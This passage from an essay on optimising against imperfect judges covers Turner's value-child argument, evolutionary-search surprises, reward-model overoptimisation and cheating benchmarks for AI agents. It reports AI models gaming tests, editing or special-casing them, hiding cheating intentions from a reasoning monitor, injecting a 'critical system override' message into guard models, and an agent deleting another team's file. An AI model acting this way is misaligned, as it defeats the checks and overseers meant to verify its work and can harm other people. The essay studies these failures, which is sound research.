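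Some judges can safely score every possible plan. For example, no plan can fool a judge that gives 1 to a single plan, such as sitting in a chair and chewing gum in an exactly specified way, and 0 to everything else. Turner accepted this exception and narrowed the claim to plans that people could not have specified themselves, which are the ones they want a powerful AI for.

### Not running searches for ways to cause harm

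Arbital's *Non-adversarial principle* turns a similar idea into a rule that designers should never run a computation that is searching for ways to hurt them. Suppose an AI has to put a strawberry on a plate and its designers want to keep it off the internet. If they cut the cable, the AI may still look for ways to get online, and they are relying on it to find none. Under the principle, they should build an AI that doesn't look for ways to get online.

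A system made of an actor and a judge breaks this rule by design, because the actor tries to fool the judge. Turner compares such a system to a toaster with a small refrigerator inside, an image he took from an earlier statement of the rule.

The danger of a flawed judge depends on the actor's goal. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research non-profit FAR AI, discusses "helper" models that train or check a main system. The main system is more likely to exploit a helper if it is being optimised for the helper's output, and less likely to if its goal is largely independent of that output, as with a tool that inspects a model's internals for signs of hidden goals. So the same flawed judge could be fairly safe when used to inspect a system but dangerous when the system is optimised for its score. The main system's ability also matters, including how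 much computing power it can spend on finding an exploit.

### Wanting the diamonds

Turner argues in follow-up essays that these problems come from one design, and that alignment doesn't require a judge nobody can fool. Value-child wants to work hard and rates plans along the way, but finding a plan he would rate highly isn't his goal.

Turner describes his first day at school with his new values. His friends start talking about a video game. He predicts that he will daydream about it in maths and not work as hard as he wants to, so he asks another boy about a homework problem and walks away. He makes this choice after considering one or two options, without searching for the highest-rated plan in existence.

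On this view, a value is an influence on decisions. Someone's love of sweets might consist of thousands of small habits, such as reaching for a sweet when they see one. If they lost a few of these habits, they would still love sweets. A small error in a maximiser's score is more dangerous, because the maximiser will seek out the plans where the error is largest. Turner concludes that an agent's values can be imperfect and still produce good results, since the values direct the search and no part of the agent is looking for plans that exploit their flaws.

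*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* reaches a compatible conclusion about AIs that follow rules or virtues. Their motivations need to produce safe behaviour only on the inputs they actually meet that give them a chance to go rogue, which is a much smaller task than scoring every possible plan. The essay acknowledges that an AI which also has long-term goals might find a harmful plan that its rules narrowly fail to exclude.

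### Does the diamond-lover still rank its plans?

The strongest replies ask whether value-child really escapes. Turner sketched some code for an agent that values diamonds, and in outline it does this:

```
plan = do nothing
repeat:
    suggest 5 changes to the plan
    make the first change that raises predicted diamonds
    stop when no suggestion helps
```

This is hill climbing, with predicted diamonds as U. Rohin Shah pointed out that it looks like an ordinary planner, and that replacing "predicted diamonds" with "predicted verdict" would turn it into the kind of agent Turner warns about. In both cases, the agent chooses plans using a number that can be wrong.

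It matters which number the agent uses. Here are invented figures for three plans. The last two columns assume that the agent learned from examples to call any clear stone a diamond.

| Plan | Real diamonds | Verdict the agent expects | "Diamonds" the agent expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improve the furnace | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Confuse the judge | 0 | 10,000,000 | 0 |
| Grow clear quartz | 0 | 0 | 5,000 |

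An agent that wants a high score from the judge will confuse the judge to get it, but an agent that wants diamonds rejects that plan because it can see that the plan makes none. Turner is right that valuing the outcome removes a large class of bad plans that would otherwise win, namely those the agent recognises as tricks. But this agent still grows quartz instead of diamonds, because it does not recognise that plan as a trick.

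Shah gave the quartz example to show how the error could arise. If trainers reward an agent for thinking about pretty, transparent rocks when those rocks happen to be diamonds, it may learn to value pretty, transparent rocks, including quartz. Or they may reward it for a picture of diamonds that they mistook for real ones. Another reader observed that the conflict remains in such a case. The agent is satisfied with its quartz, and only the programmer, whom the story leaves out, thinks it has exploited a loophole.

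Turner answered that an agent is more than a planner with a replaceable score, because training shapes which plans occur to it. An agent rewarded for pleasing a judge will think of studying the judge's weaknesses, whereas one rewarded for making diamonds will mostly think about furnaces. This is a good point, but it makes the argument depend on how the agent was trained, and Shah noted that the essays had said little about how to get that training right. Turner also admitted to having no exact definition separating the two kinds of agent.

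Designs with a judge seem to have two problems, since someone has to give the agent the right aim and also build a judge it can't fool. Designs without a judge have only the first. But Shah thought both problems came from a deeper one, the difficulty of telling whether an AI's plans are good. Someone who solved that could build either kind of agent. Without a solution, either design would probably produce an agent that pursued the wrong thing, such as quartz.

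A judge also has an advantage. If people don't yet know whether they prefer diamonds or sapphires, a judge can give the highest score to a plan that helps them find out, which an agent with fixed values can't easily do. After a long exchange, the commenter defending Turner's view still thought direct values were more promising but agreed that this wasn't obvious, which seems right.

### Would a reflective agent avoid fooling itself?

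Even an agent with a perfect concept of diamonds makes mistakes in its forecasts, and a wide search will select for them. Turner answers that a sensible agent would anticipate this. According to a reader of Turner and Baker, a naive maximiser predicts what would happen if it carried out a given plan, but never what would happen if it chose its plans by a given method. If it made the second prediction about searching every plan, it would expect the winning plan to be a mistake and would choose another method.

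As a made-up example, suppose the best ordinary plan among n plans is worth 10 × log₁₀(n). Suppose also that one plan in a million fools the agent, so that the agent forecasts a higher value for it than for any ordinary plan, but it is actually worth −1,000.

| Plans considered | Expected V of the winner |
|---|---|
| 100 | 20 |
| 1,000 | 29 |
| 10,000 | 30 |
| 100,000 | −50 |
| 1,000,000 | −610 |

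An agent that knew these figures would stop after about 4,200 plans without being told to. If it wrongly thought that only one plan in a billion could fool it, it would continue to about 4.1 million, and by then the chance that it had met a misleading plan would be 98%. Reflection helps to the extent that the agent can estimate its own errors, and the errors it knows least about are the most likely to mislead it.

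Wei Dai objected that people reflect on their own thinking and still join cults, fall for scams and adopt disastrous ideologies. Turner replied that in most of those cases somebody else was trying to deceive them. Dai agreed about some, but thought a lot of crazy philosophies come from people who are honestly trying to answer hard questions. Turner accepted that dangerous ideas might be more common than he had assumed. Dai also pointed out that an AI as capable as a whole society may have to consider as many ideas as a society does, so it can't rely on thinking of only two or three plans.

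Competition gives designers another reason to search widely. One reader suspected that Turner's advice amounted to not building systems that search for high-scoring plans, and said this would work only if planning were not useful or everyone could be persuaded to stop. Turner denied wanting to give up planning. He argued that a maximiser that examines every plan wastes effort defending its own score against inputs it chose to examine, so an agent that closes off bad parts of X should beat it. This argument is convincing against brute-force search, which nobody has the computing power to run anyway, but less so against a rival that considers ten times as many plans and usually comes to no harm.

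### Searching now or acting from habit

Much of this argument depends on when the search takes place. A chess program can search through possible moves when its turn comes. A grandmaster playing very fast chess mostly relies on what thousands of earlier games have taught them. The AI researcher Beren Millidge calls these direct and amortised optimisation. If s is the situation the agent faces, they look like this:

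direct: f(s) = the x in X with the highest U(x, s)

amortised: f(s) = g(s), where earlier training has already fixed the rule g

A direct optimiser with more computing power when it makes a decision can examine more candidates, including more that it scores too highly. An amortised optimiser computes an answer that resembles what worked before, and improving it requires more or better experience.

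A system can perform well on habits alone. Ruoss and colleagues (2024), in *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*, trained a network on ten million games in which a conventional chess engine had rated the moves. The network reached a blitz rating of 2895 against human players on the website Lichess without searching through future positions. The engine had done most of the search earlier, when it rated the moves.

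A system can also combine the two by taking its candidates from habit and then favouring those with a higher score. A commenter on *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs* worked out that if deviating from habit has a cost of a certain form, the best policy chooses x with probability proportional to

P(x) × e^U(x)

where P(x) is how likely the agent was to think of x in the first place. For instance, an ordinary plan with P = 0.01 and U = 3 gets a weight of about 0.2. A bizarre plan with P = 10^−12 and U = 20 gets about 0.0005, so the agent is some 400 times as likely to choose the ordinary one. A plain maximiser would choose the bizarre one every time. However, the protection fails if a flaw in the judge can raise U to 10 million, since no realistic P is small enough to cancel that.

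The same discussion compared two ways of getting a 600-token essay praising a company from GPT-3, a 2020 language model. Sampling would produce something readable. One commenter expected a search for the highest-scoring essay to return the word "good" 600 times instead. This was a guess, but it fits Stahlberg and Byrne's finding that exact search can return empty translations.

### What do current models do?

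Language models can plan ahead as they write, even though they learn from text and produce each word piece with a fixed computation, which makes their behaviour look like habit. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025) traced the internal activity of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku as it wrote rhyming couplets. After a line ending in "grab it", the model represented "rabbit" and "habit" as possible endings for the next line before it had written any of that line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line ending in "habit" instead. So the model was choosing an ending and then writing towards it, though it seems to have considered only a few.

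Bush and colleagues, in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), found something closer to real search in a small network that had learned by trial and error to play Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. The network formed plans internally, although nobody had built a planner into it, and changing those plans changed its moves. Its method resembled searching forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at once. Training a network to act well can therefore produce one that searches.

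Reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, often try several approaches and drop the ones that fail. This is a search at decision time, but the candidates come from the model's learned habits. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after training on problems with checkable answers. The trained models did better on a single attempt, but the original models solved more problems when given enough attempts at each. This suggests that training had mainly made good approaches more likely without adding new ones. *ProRL* (Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that longer training produced solutions that the original model missed however often it tried. So the set of plans that occur to a model isn't fixed, and it probably grows as companies train for longer.

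None of this looks like a maximiser working through every possible plan, so in that respect Turner's picture fits current models better than the one he criticised. But a model can also fool a judge out of habit. Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, read an OpenAI model's written reasoning during training on programming tasks. Sometimes the model wrote that it would get past the tests without solving the problem, and then did so. Training had rewarded the trick often enough for the model to think of it early, without searching a vast space. When the researchers penalised the model for writing down such intentions, it learned to hide them and went on cheating.

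Developers also add search from outside the model. In best-of-N sampling, the model generates N candidate answers and a separate judge picks the winner. The model may not be optimising for the judge's score, but the system will still return the answer the judge overrates most if the error is large enough. When N is a few dozen, the judge only has to be right about answers the model was fairly likely to write. Increasing N adds answers the model would rarely give, which the judge has probably had less practice scoring.

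## What have real searches over large spaces returned?

Engineers were finding maxima they hadn't expected long before anyone used a language model as a judge. Many early cases come from evolutionary search, which keeps a population of candidates, copies the high-scoring ones with random changes, discards the rest and repeats. Users only supply a way to generate candidates and a way to score them, so they often have little idea what the winner will look like.

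### Circuits that used the room

In 1996 Adrian Thompson, at the University of Sussex, searched for a circuit that could tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone. He used a corner of 10 by 10 cells on a chip that can be rewired by loading a string of bits. Each candidate was a string of 1,800 bits, so X had 2^1800 members, or about 10^542. To score a candidate, a computer loaded it onto the chip, fed in each tone, and took the difference between the average output voltages for the two tones.

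Thompson described the winning circuit in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*. After a few thousand generations, it separated the tones almost perfectly without a clock, which an engineer would normally use to time such signals. Thompson then held cells at a fixed value to find out which ones mattered. Only about a third did, including a few with no wired path to the output. Those few must have influenced the others through a physical effect that doesn't appear in the wiring diagram.

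The circuit did worse when Thompson moved it to another part of the same chip, or took it outside the roughly 10°C range in which it had evolved. An engineer would want a design that works on any chip of that type, but U measured performance only on one corner of one chip in one laboratory. Thompson later scored candidates on several chips at different temperatures, which produced much more robust circuits.

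Jon Bird and Paul Layzell, also at Sussex, reported a stranger result in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications for Modelling the Evolution of Novel Sensors* (2002). Their candidates were ways of connecting transistors through about 1,500 switches on a circuit board, and U rewarded an output that oscillated at a chosen frequency. They wanted an oscillator, a circuit that generates its own wave, but some of the high-scoring circuits instead picked up a signal from nearby computers, using the tracks on the circuit board as an aerial, and amplified it. U depended only on the output, so the source of the wave did not affect the score.

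Both experiments defined X as a list of switch settings. But the scores came from real devices, so any physical effect that changed the reading could help a candidate score higher, and nobody had listed those effects.

### An antenna like a bent paper clip

The winner of a search can be strange and still be good. In March 2006, NASA launched the three small satellites of its Space Technology 5 mission with antennas found by an evolutionary search. Hornby, Globus and colleagues describe the work in *Automated Antenna Design with Evolutionary Algorithms* (2006). Each candidate was a set of instructions for bending wire, and the antenna had to fit inside a cylinder about 15 cm high and 15 cm wide. A simulator computed U, which combined signal strength at the angles the mission needed with a measure of how well the antenna matched the radio at two frequencies.

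The winning antennas looked like bent paper clips, and an engineer probably wouldn't have drawn one. A pair of them was 93% efficient, compared with 38% for a pair of the conventional helical antennas the mission had originally ordered. When mission planners changed the orbit, the team changed U to match and had new hardware within about a month.

This search went much better than the radio search because the simulator could calculate nearly everything the mission required of an antenna, and the physics of thin wires is well understood. The engineers also built the winning antenna and measured it before launch, so if the simulator had been wrong about some odd shape, they would have lost a few weeks rather than a satellite.

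### Simulators with gaps

Other simulators have done worse. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018), in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, collected first-hand accounts from researchers whose evolutionary searches had surprised them. Four of these show the pattern clearly:

| Search space | Score | What came back | What the specification left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creatures made of connected blocks | Average speed over ten simulated seconds | Tall, rigid creatures that fell over | Movement under the creature's own power |
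| Systems of lenses | A formal optical specification | A design twice as good as the supposed best, with one lens over 20 metres thick | A limit on thickness |
| Arrangements of carbon atoms | Low energy in a physics model | Every atom on the same point | A rule against atoms overlapping |
| Programs that brake a landing aircraft | Low stress on the aircraft, cable and pilot | A force so enormous that the simulator recorded it as zero | The largest number the simulator could store |

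Robert Feldt, who reported the aircraft case, became suspicious because nearly perfect programs appeared almost at once for a problem he expected to be hard. He looked for a bug in the search, found none, and then found the overflow in the simulator.

When researchers ruled out one unwanted result, the search sometimes returned another. Peter Krcah wanted block creatures that could jump, and first scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Most of the winners were about 15 cm tall and jumped about 7 cm, but some were tall towers that stood still. He then changed the score to the greatest height reached by the block that started closest to the ground. This ruled out the towers, and the new scores were up to ten times higher. When he watched the creatures, he saw a heavy head on a long thin pole. The creature kicked its foot off the ground and somersaulted as it fell,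 which swung the foot high into the air without a jump. In the carbon search, after the physicists banned overlapping atoms, the search returned an arrangement that broke a different physical law, and they ended the collaboration.

In each of these cases, a person looking at the winner could tell immediately that something was wrong. The experts had never written down a limit on the lens's thickness because no human designer would have proposed a lens as thick as a house.

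### Images that no camera took

When a score is learned, nobody writes its formula, so it is harder to say in advance what the score leaves out. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2015) evolved images to maximise U, the AlexNet network's confidence that an image belonged to a given category. The network had learned to sort photographs into 1,000 categories from about 1.3 million examples. There are about 10^473,000 colour images of 256 by 256 pixels, and hardly any of them look like photographs.

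In one experiment, the candidates were images that a small pattern-generating program could draw. After 5,000 generations, AlexNet's median confidence across the 1,000 categories was 88%. Most of the images looked to people like abstract designs, though some shared a feature with the object in their category, such as the yellow and black stripes of a school bus. Images that the search built pixel by pixel looked like static, and AlexNet's median confidence for these was about 22%. But on a simpler network that recognised handwritten digits, confidence for static images reached 99.99%.

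The training examples all belonged to one of the categories, so the networks had never had to distinguish a school bus from something that wasn't an object. Nguyen and colleagues retrained AlexNet with the fooling images as an extra category and ran the search again. Median confidence fell from 88% to 12%, but the same retraining hardly helped the digit network.

Later work suggests that what a search returns depends heavily on how the network was trained. Santurkar, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, trained a network on images that an attacker kept altering to fool it. When they searched for high-scoring images, they got recognisable dogs, birds and landscapes. So the highest-scoring image of a cat may look like a cat. But networks trained this way still make mistakes. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness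 Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained one that reached 74% accuracy on small images altered by an attacker, while people level off at around 90%.

### How much search is too much?

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the decline in V directly in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Asking people to rate hundreds of thousands of answers would have cost too much, so the researchers used a large "gold" reward model in place of people and took its scores as V. They trained smaller proxy models on the gold model's comparisons and used them as U. They then optimised a language model's answers against each proxy, either by best-of-N sampling, with N up to 60,000, or by further training.

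They expressed the amount of optimisation as a distance d, where d² is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it compares the selected answers with the model's ordinary ones. For best-of-N sampling,

d² = ln N − (N − 1)/N

and the gain in V fitted the curve

gain = d × (α − β × d)

where α and β depend on the proxy. V peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.25, the curve looks like this:

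| N | d | Gain in V |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.2 | 0.83 |
| 150 | 2.0 | 1.00 |
| 10,000 | 2.9 | 0.81 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.6 | 0.38 |
| 24,000,000 | 4.0 | 0 |

The first ten samples bring most of the benefit, and losing all of it takes a search more than two million times larger. Larger proxies and more training comparisons generally gave a higher peak. The gold model was only a stand-in for people, so the experiments didn't measure what people would have thought of the answers, but engineers could use the observed pattern of decline in their planning.

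One later remedy is to train several proxies and give each answer the lowest score that any of them assigns it. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) found in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* that this nearly eliminated the decline in a similar set-up. But Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) found in *Helping or Herding?* that the proxies in an ensemble often have the same errors, in which case they all overrate the same answer.

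### Texts that say almost nothing

Developers now often use an ordinary language model to judge answers. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), Zhao, Liu and colleagues describe a training run in which a judge compared each answer with a reference answer to decide whether it was correct. The model's answers shrank to openings such as "Let's solve this problem step by step", with no solution, and the judge kept accepting them. The researchers tried such texts on other judges, and even a lone colon sometimes passed. GPT-4o accepted it about a third of the time in the worst cases.

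The search space X was every text the model could write, and the score U was whether the judge accepted the text. The judge was instructed to check whether the answer was correct, but its training had not made it reliably reject texts that contained no answer. The researchers added 20,000 openings with no answer, labelled as wrong, to a judge's training data, and that judge then rejected nearly all such texts. This is good evidence that the training works against the tricks they tested, but a new search against the improved judge could find others.

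An answer can even win without any connection to the question. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2025), Zheng, Pang and colleagues submitted the same text in reply to every question on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test in which a language model picks the better of two answers. They imitated the layout of the judge's instructions and used random search to improve the text's opening. The text won 86.5% of the comparisons. Unlike the collapsed training run, this was a deliberate attack, so it shows that X contains such answers, not that an ordinary search would return them.

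Georgiev and colleagues saw a search produce this sort of text without any such plan. They gave AlphaEvolve a logic puzzle with three doors hiding $0, $100 and $110, and three guards who lied or told the truth by different rules. A candidate was a program that asked two yes-or-no questions and then opened a door. Cheap language models played the guards, and U was the average prize over all 36 arrangements of doors and guards.

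Within minutes the search found a strategy that should have won $110 every time, but it earned $83 on average because the guards kept getting the logic wrong. Rewording the questions raised this to $94. AlphaEvolve then proposed in its notes to attack the simulation with a prompt injection, which is text that overrides a model's instructions. A false claim of a system error earned $103. The best strategy used a message declaring a "critical system override" and telling the guard to act as a truth-teller, which earned the full $110.

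This result had no fault when measured in dollars. But under the puzzle's rules some guards lie, and the score did not penalise persuading them to stop lying.

The same team ran a game in which programs paid a fee to question an "oracle", another cheap language model, about a hidden mathematical function. The researchers had instructed the oracle not to reveal the function, but the best programs asked questions that made it repeat the formula in its reply. The researchers then restricted it to yes-or-no answers. This stopped it from revealing the formula, but its answers were often wrong.

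### Programs that passed their tests

Searches over programs have long done this too. GenProg, an early system that evolved repairs for faulty code, scored each candidate by the number of tests it passed. Lehman and colleagues report that when engineers gave it a broken sorting program, its repaired version always returned an empty list, which the tests counted as sorted. In another experiment, U compared each program's output with correct answers stored in files. One candidate deleted the files, and from then on every program in the population got a perfect score.

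Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, had a more public version of this problem in February 2025. Its AI CUDA Engineer searched for faster kernels, which are small programs that run on graphics chips. It scored each kernel on speed, provided that the output matched a trusted program's. The company announced speed-ups of 10 to 100 times. Within days, a user reported that one kernel was about three times slower than the standard code. The specification didn't require a kernel to compute its own answer, and outside programmers worked out that a kernel could skip most of its calculation and return memory that still held the trusted program's answer. Sakana confirmed that its system had exploited the evaluation code's handling of memory, and began revising its tests and results.

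Pure mathematics offers fewer things to tamper with, but Georgiev and colleagues still report what they call a "cheating phenomenon". In the first problem they tried, AlphaEvolve could propose any function f, and a program estimated this quantity, which it tried to make as large as possible:

U(f) = the smallest value, for t between 0 and 1, of ∫ f(x) f(x + t) dx, divided by (∫ |f(x)| dx)²

The search always ended with a highly irregular function and an impossibly high score. A computer can evaluate a function at only finitely many points, so it has to guess the areas between them. If it checks 1,000 evenly spaced points, a tall spike between two of them adds to the true area but not to the estimate, while a spike on one of them adds far too much to the estimate. Because X contained every function, there was always one that made the estimate badly wrong.

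The researchers knew the scores were impossible because mathematicians had already proved that no function exceeds 0.411. In a problem with no proven limit, a moderately inflated score might have been mistaken for a discovery. They say that if they tried again, they would allow only bounded step functions with fixed step sizes, for which such areas are easy to calculate correctly. That restriction had worked in several related problems, where AlphaEvolve improved on the published records.

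When the score is exact, a winner that looks odd is still a valid discovery. The same paper reports a search for a large set of points on a 64 by 64 grid in which no three points form an isosceles triangle. There are 2^4096 possible sets, about 10^1233, but a computer can check every triangle in any one of them. Other mathematicians had found 110 points and spent months looking for 112. With some advice about symmetry, AlphaEvolve found 112 in a few days.

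*The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) describes the aim of such systems as finding the program p with the highest V(p), where V is the evaluator's number. It adds that finding such a program is strong evidence only if the evaluator is reliable. That condition matters because the notation uses one letter for both what the evaluator measures and what the researcher wants, and the spikes and empty lists all scored well without being what the researcher wanted. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026) says the mathematician has to design a score that "genuinely" reflects the intended mathematics.

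### Agents with impossible jobs

An AI agent can edit files, run programs and often use the internet, so its search space is much larger than the set of answers to a question. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured how agents use this freedom by giving them programming tasks that nobody could do honestly. They changed the tests in two existing sets of coding problems to contradict the written specifications. For example, a specification might imply that a function should return 2, while the test required 3. They told the agents to follow the specification and leave the tests alone, so any agent that passed must have cheated.

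GPT-5, then OpenAI's newest model, passed 76% of the tasks in a set of realistic software repairs, but only 2.9% in a set of short, self-contained problems. Some agents edited the tests. Others counted how often a test called their function and changed the answer accordingly, or returned an object that compared as equal to anything. A ban on editing tests removes only the first group of candidates from X.

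Small changes to the set-up had large effects:

| Change | Model | Cheating before | Cheating after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter instructions, short problems | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| Stricter instructions, short problems | o3 | over 85% | 33% |
| Option to stop and ask for a human, software repairs | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
| Option to stop and ask for a human, software repairs | o3 | 49% | 12% |

The option to stop enlarged the search space. Without it, an agent that noticed the contradiction could only fail, try again or cheat. Stopping scored higher on V, and OpenAI's models mostly chose it, although Claude Opus 4.1 changed much less. When the researchers hid the tests, cheating fell almost to zero, but the agents also did worse on ordinary problems, where seeing the tests helps an honest programmer.

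These models are now more than a year old, but newer ones have also cheated. In its cybersecurity tests, UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, counted an agent as cheating if it went outside the scope of the task or broke the rules. Nobody had prompted the models to cheat. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, all five models cheated at least once, and when asked afterwards, they described the cheating as wrong less than half the time.

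Sometimes the designers are mistaken about X itself. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of incidents in which its models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the real internet.

### How often does this happen?

Most of the cases above became known because they were surprising or embarrassing, so we can't tell from them how common such results are. Lehman and colleagues asked researchers for surprising stories, received 90 submissions and published 32. Nobody knows how many other evolutionary searches returned useful but unsurprising results. The published collection also includes searches whose winner was better than the researchers had thought possible.

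*Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, a larger collection from Reward Hacking in the Wild, has the same weakness. It gathers 3,607 public complaints about AI agents, which it labels as reports rather than verified events. A language model sorted the complaints and classed only 217 (6%) as reward hacking. We can't calculate a rate from any of these reports without knowing how many jobs the agents did.

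Even when researchers report a rate, it depends on what they divide by. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, notes that one earlier audit of a well-known set of cybersecurity tasks found cheating in 0.3% of all logs, and another found it in 3.4% of successful attempts. Kouremetis ran 22 models on 23 tasks under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 attempts. With the ordinary instructions, 37.1% of the passes involved cheating. The models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1% honestly. A strict warning against cheating lowered the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, although four models cheated more when given the warning.

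Comparing models' cheating rates fairly requires the same tasks and a reliable way to detect cheating. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants exploits in ordinary computing tasks so that software can automatically record whether an agent uses one. Every run then includes a known opportunity to cheat, so the cheating rate is the share of all runs in which the agent used an exploit.

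The widest recent comparison is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. It reports the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario, in which an agent had to free up space in a shared file store and deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using. The score measured free space and did not account for the effect on the other team.

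| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Google's Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

All the models faced the same scenarios, so the same exploits were available to each. The presence of a bad candidate in X therefore predicts an agent's choice much less well than the argument about unforeseen maxima suggests, at least for agents that consider only a few plans. Cheating rates differ almost eightfold among the three Google models, so the developer alone doesn't explain the spread. A low rate could mean that a model had learned not to cheat, that it did the job honestly without being tempted, or that it failed to notice the exploit. The last explanation is hard to believe for a leading model such as GPT-6.2 Astra. Some models may also recognise a test and behave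 better than they would in real use.

What an agent has recently seen also affects whether it cheats. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. When the agents knew that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen anyone else's work. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat succeed, 94% cheated. Their task and tests were the same, but they had now seen a plan that might never have occurred to them. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

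A low cheating rate gives less protection if someone selects the best of many runs. Suppose an agent cheats in 0.8% of runs, and a developer runs it many times on the same job and keeps the highest-scoring result. If cheating always scores higher than honest work, the chance of keeping a cheat is 1 − 0.992^N for N runs, which is 8% for 10 runs and 55% for 100. An average can also hide one bad scenario. If the 0.8% were an average over 25 scenarios and all the cheating came from one of them, the rate in that scenario would be 20%, and the best of 10 runs there would be a cheat 89% of the time.

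## Does a narrow, formal search space make a maximiser safe?

A chemical in a simulated cell can't edit the test that scores it, but an agent that can reach its test files sometimes edits them. *Using computers to find a cure* bases a general argument on this difference. It argues that an optimisation algorithm has no goal until someone writes a score, and that a score has to be defined on a model. On this view, people who fear that the algorithm will take over the world are imagining many extra parts that somebody would have to design and connect. It compares this fear to worrying that a mistake with a very powerful lathe could set the Earth spinning and throw everyone off.

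The author treated the well-known thought experiment in which an AI that maximises paperclips turns the whole planet into them the same way. According to the author, a real programmer would write a crude simulator in which steel wire comes out of a black box, then search for the machine movements that bend the most clips for the least electricity. The simulated world has no people or iron mines, so none of the candidate movements involves conquering anything.

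Leaving things out of the model also makes the search faster. Suppose a model has 20 quantities the search can vary, with ten settings each, which gives 10^20 candidates. Another 20 quantities describing the factory's managers would raise that to 10^40. A programmer who leaves out the managers makes the space 10^20 times smaller and rules out every plan that works by deceiving them. The author thought these two benefits generally go together, so a programmer in a hurry would tend to build the safer system.

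The user can also look at the result before acting on it, for example through a virtual camera in a model of physics. Turning a simulated result into a real one takes a good deal of work. If the search finds something stupid, the user can change the model and try again, so a bad answer would be useless but wouldn't hurt anyone.

### When is a bad answer merely useless?

Wei Dai's objections were mostly about what people would do with such a powerful algorithm. He doubted that everyone with access to it would be careful. He also asked whether someone would be tempted to build a closed loop, in which a program models the world, searches for the best action, takes it and updates the model. In such a loop, nobody has to look at the search result before the program acts on it.

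The author replied to the concern about carelessness that the mistake is easy to avoid, just as a surgeon doesn't need to be especially careful to avoid removing tonsils from the wrong end of the patient. The author also expected closed loops to arrive late and to solve nothing that their parts couldn't already solve separately. Closed loops also raise a technical problem, because a program that doesn't appear in its own model can't predict what will happen if someone damages its hardware. That was a reasonable point in 2013, but companies have built AI agents anyway, which act, observe the results and act again.

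Wei Dai's subtler worry was about answers that are wrong but persuasive. He had proposed searching for a neural network that matched a record of someone's behaviour, and the author had replied that the winning network would mostly memorise the record. Suppose a person gives their usual answer to a yes-or-no question 90% of the time. A perfect model that always predicts the usual answer will match about 900 of 1,000 recorded answers, while a network that stores the record will match all of them. The author added that this mistake would give Wei Dai "some obviously useless answers" and wouldn't destroy the world.

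But Wei Dai thought the danger lay in his next step, which was to build a superintelligent AI with good values. He might come across philosophical insights that seemed convincing but were false, and give the AI the wrong utility function because of them. The author replied that nonsense in technical fields has the advantage of not working. That is true of a drug or a bridge, which someone can test, but there is no similar test for a theory of what an AI should value, and people might act on a mistaken one for years. A bad answer is useless rather than harmful only if someone can tell that it's bad before relying on it.

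### Understanding the search

Another LessWrong writer argued in 2023 that safety depends on how well people understand the search procedure, the score and the search space. A statistician who fits a straight line to data searches an infinite set of lines, but nobody expects the fitting program to start scheming. The statistician may even be able to prove that the set contains nothing unsafe. Nobody can prove this for the set of recurrent neural networks, because they can carry out any program.

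This explains why an infinite X can be harmless while a much smaller one can be dangerous. However, a proof that X contains nothing unsafe must account for how people use the highest-scoring element. A badly fitted line does no harm on a graph but could kill patients if a hospital used it to set insulin doses.

*Domain-limited optimization*, by the research group Dovetail, hypothesises that engineers can safely build a very powerful optimiser if it affects only a small part of the world. Dovetail compares this to electricity, which can do a lot of damage but is understood well enough for engineers to keep it inside wires. Dovetail warns that some systems may stay within their limits only temporarily.

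A system's search space is different from the part of the world it affects. The evolved radio's X was a list of switch settings, yet the winning circuits depended on signals from nearby computers. A system whose X contains only sentences can affect anything its readers control. Dovetail's goal is the right one for safety, but so far the group offers only a hypothesis and an analogy, with no method for building such a system.

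### A tool that only makes suggestions

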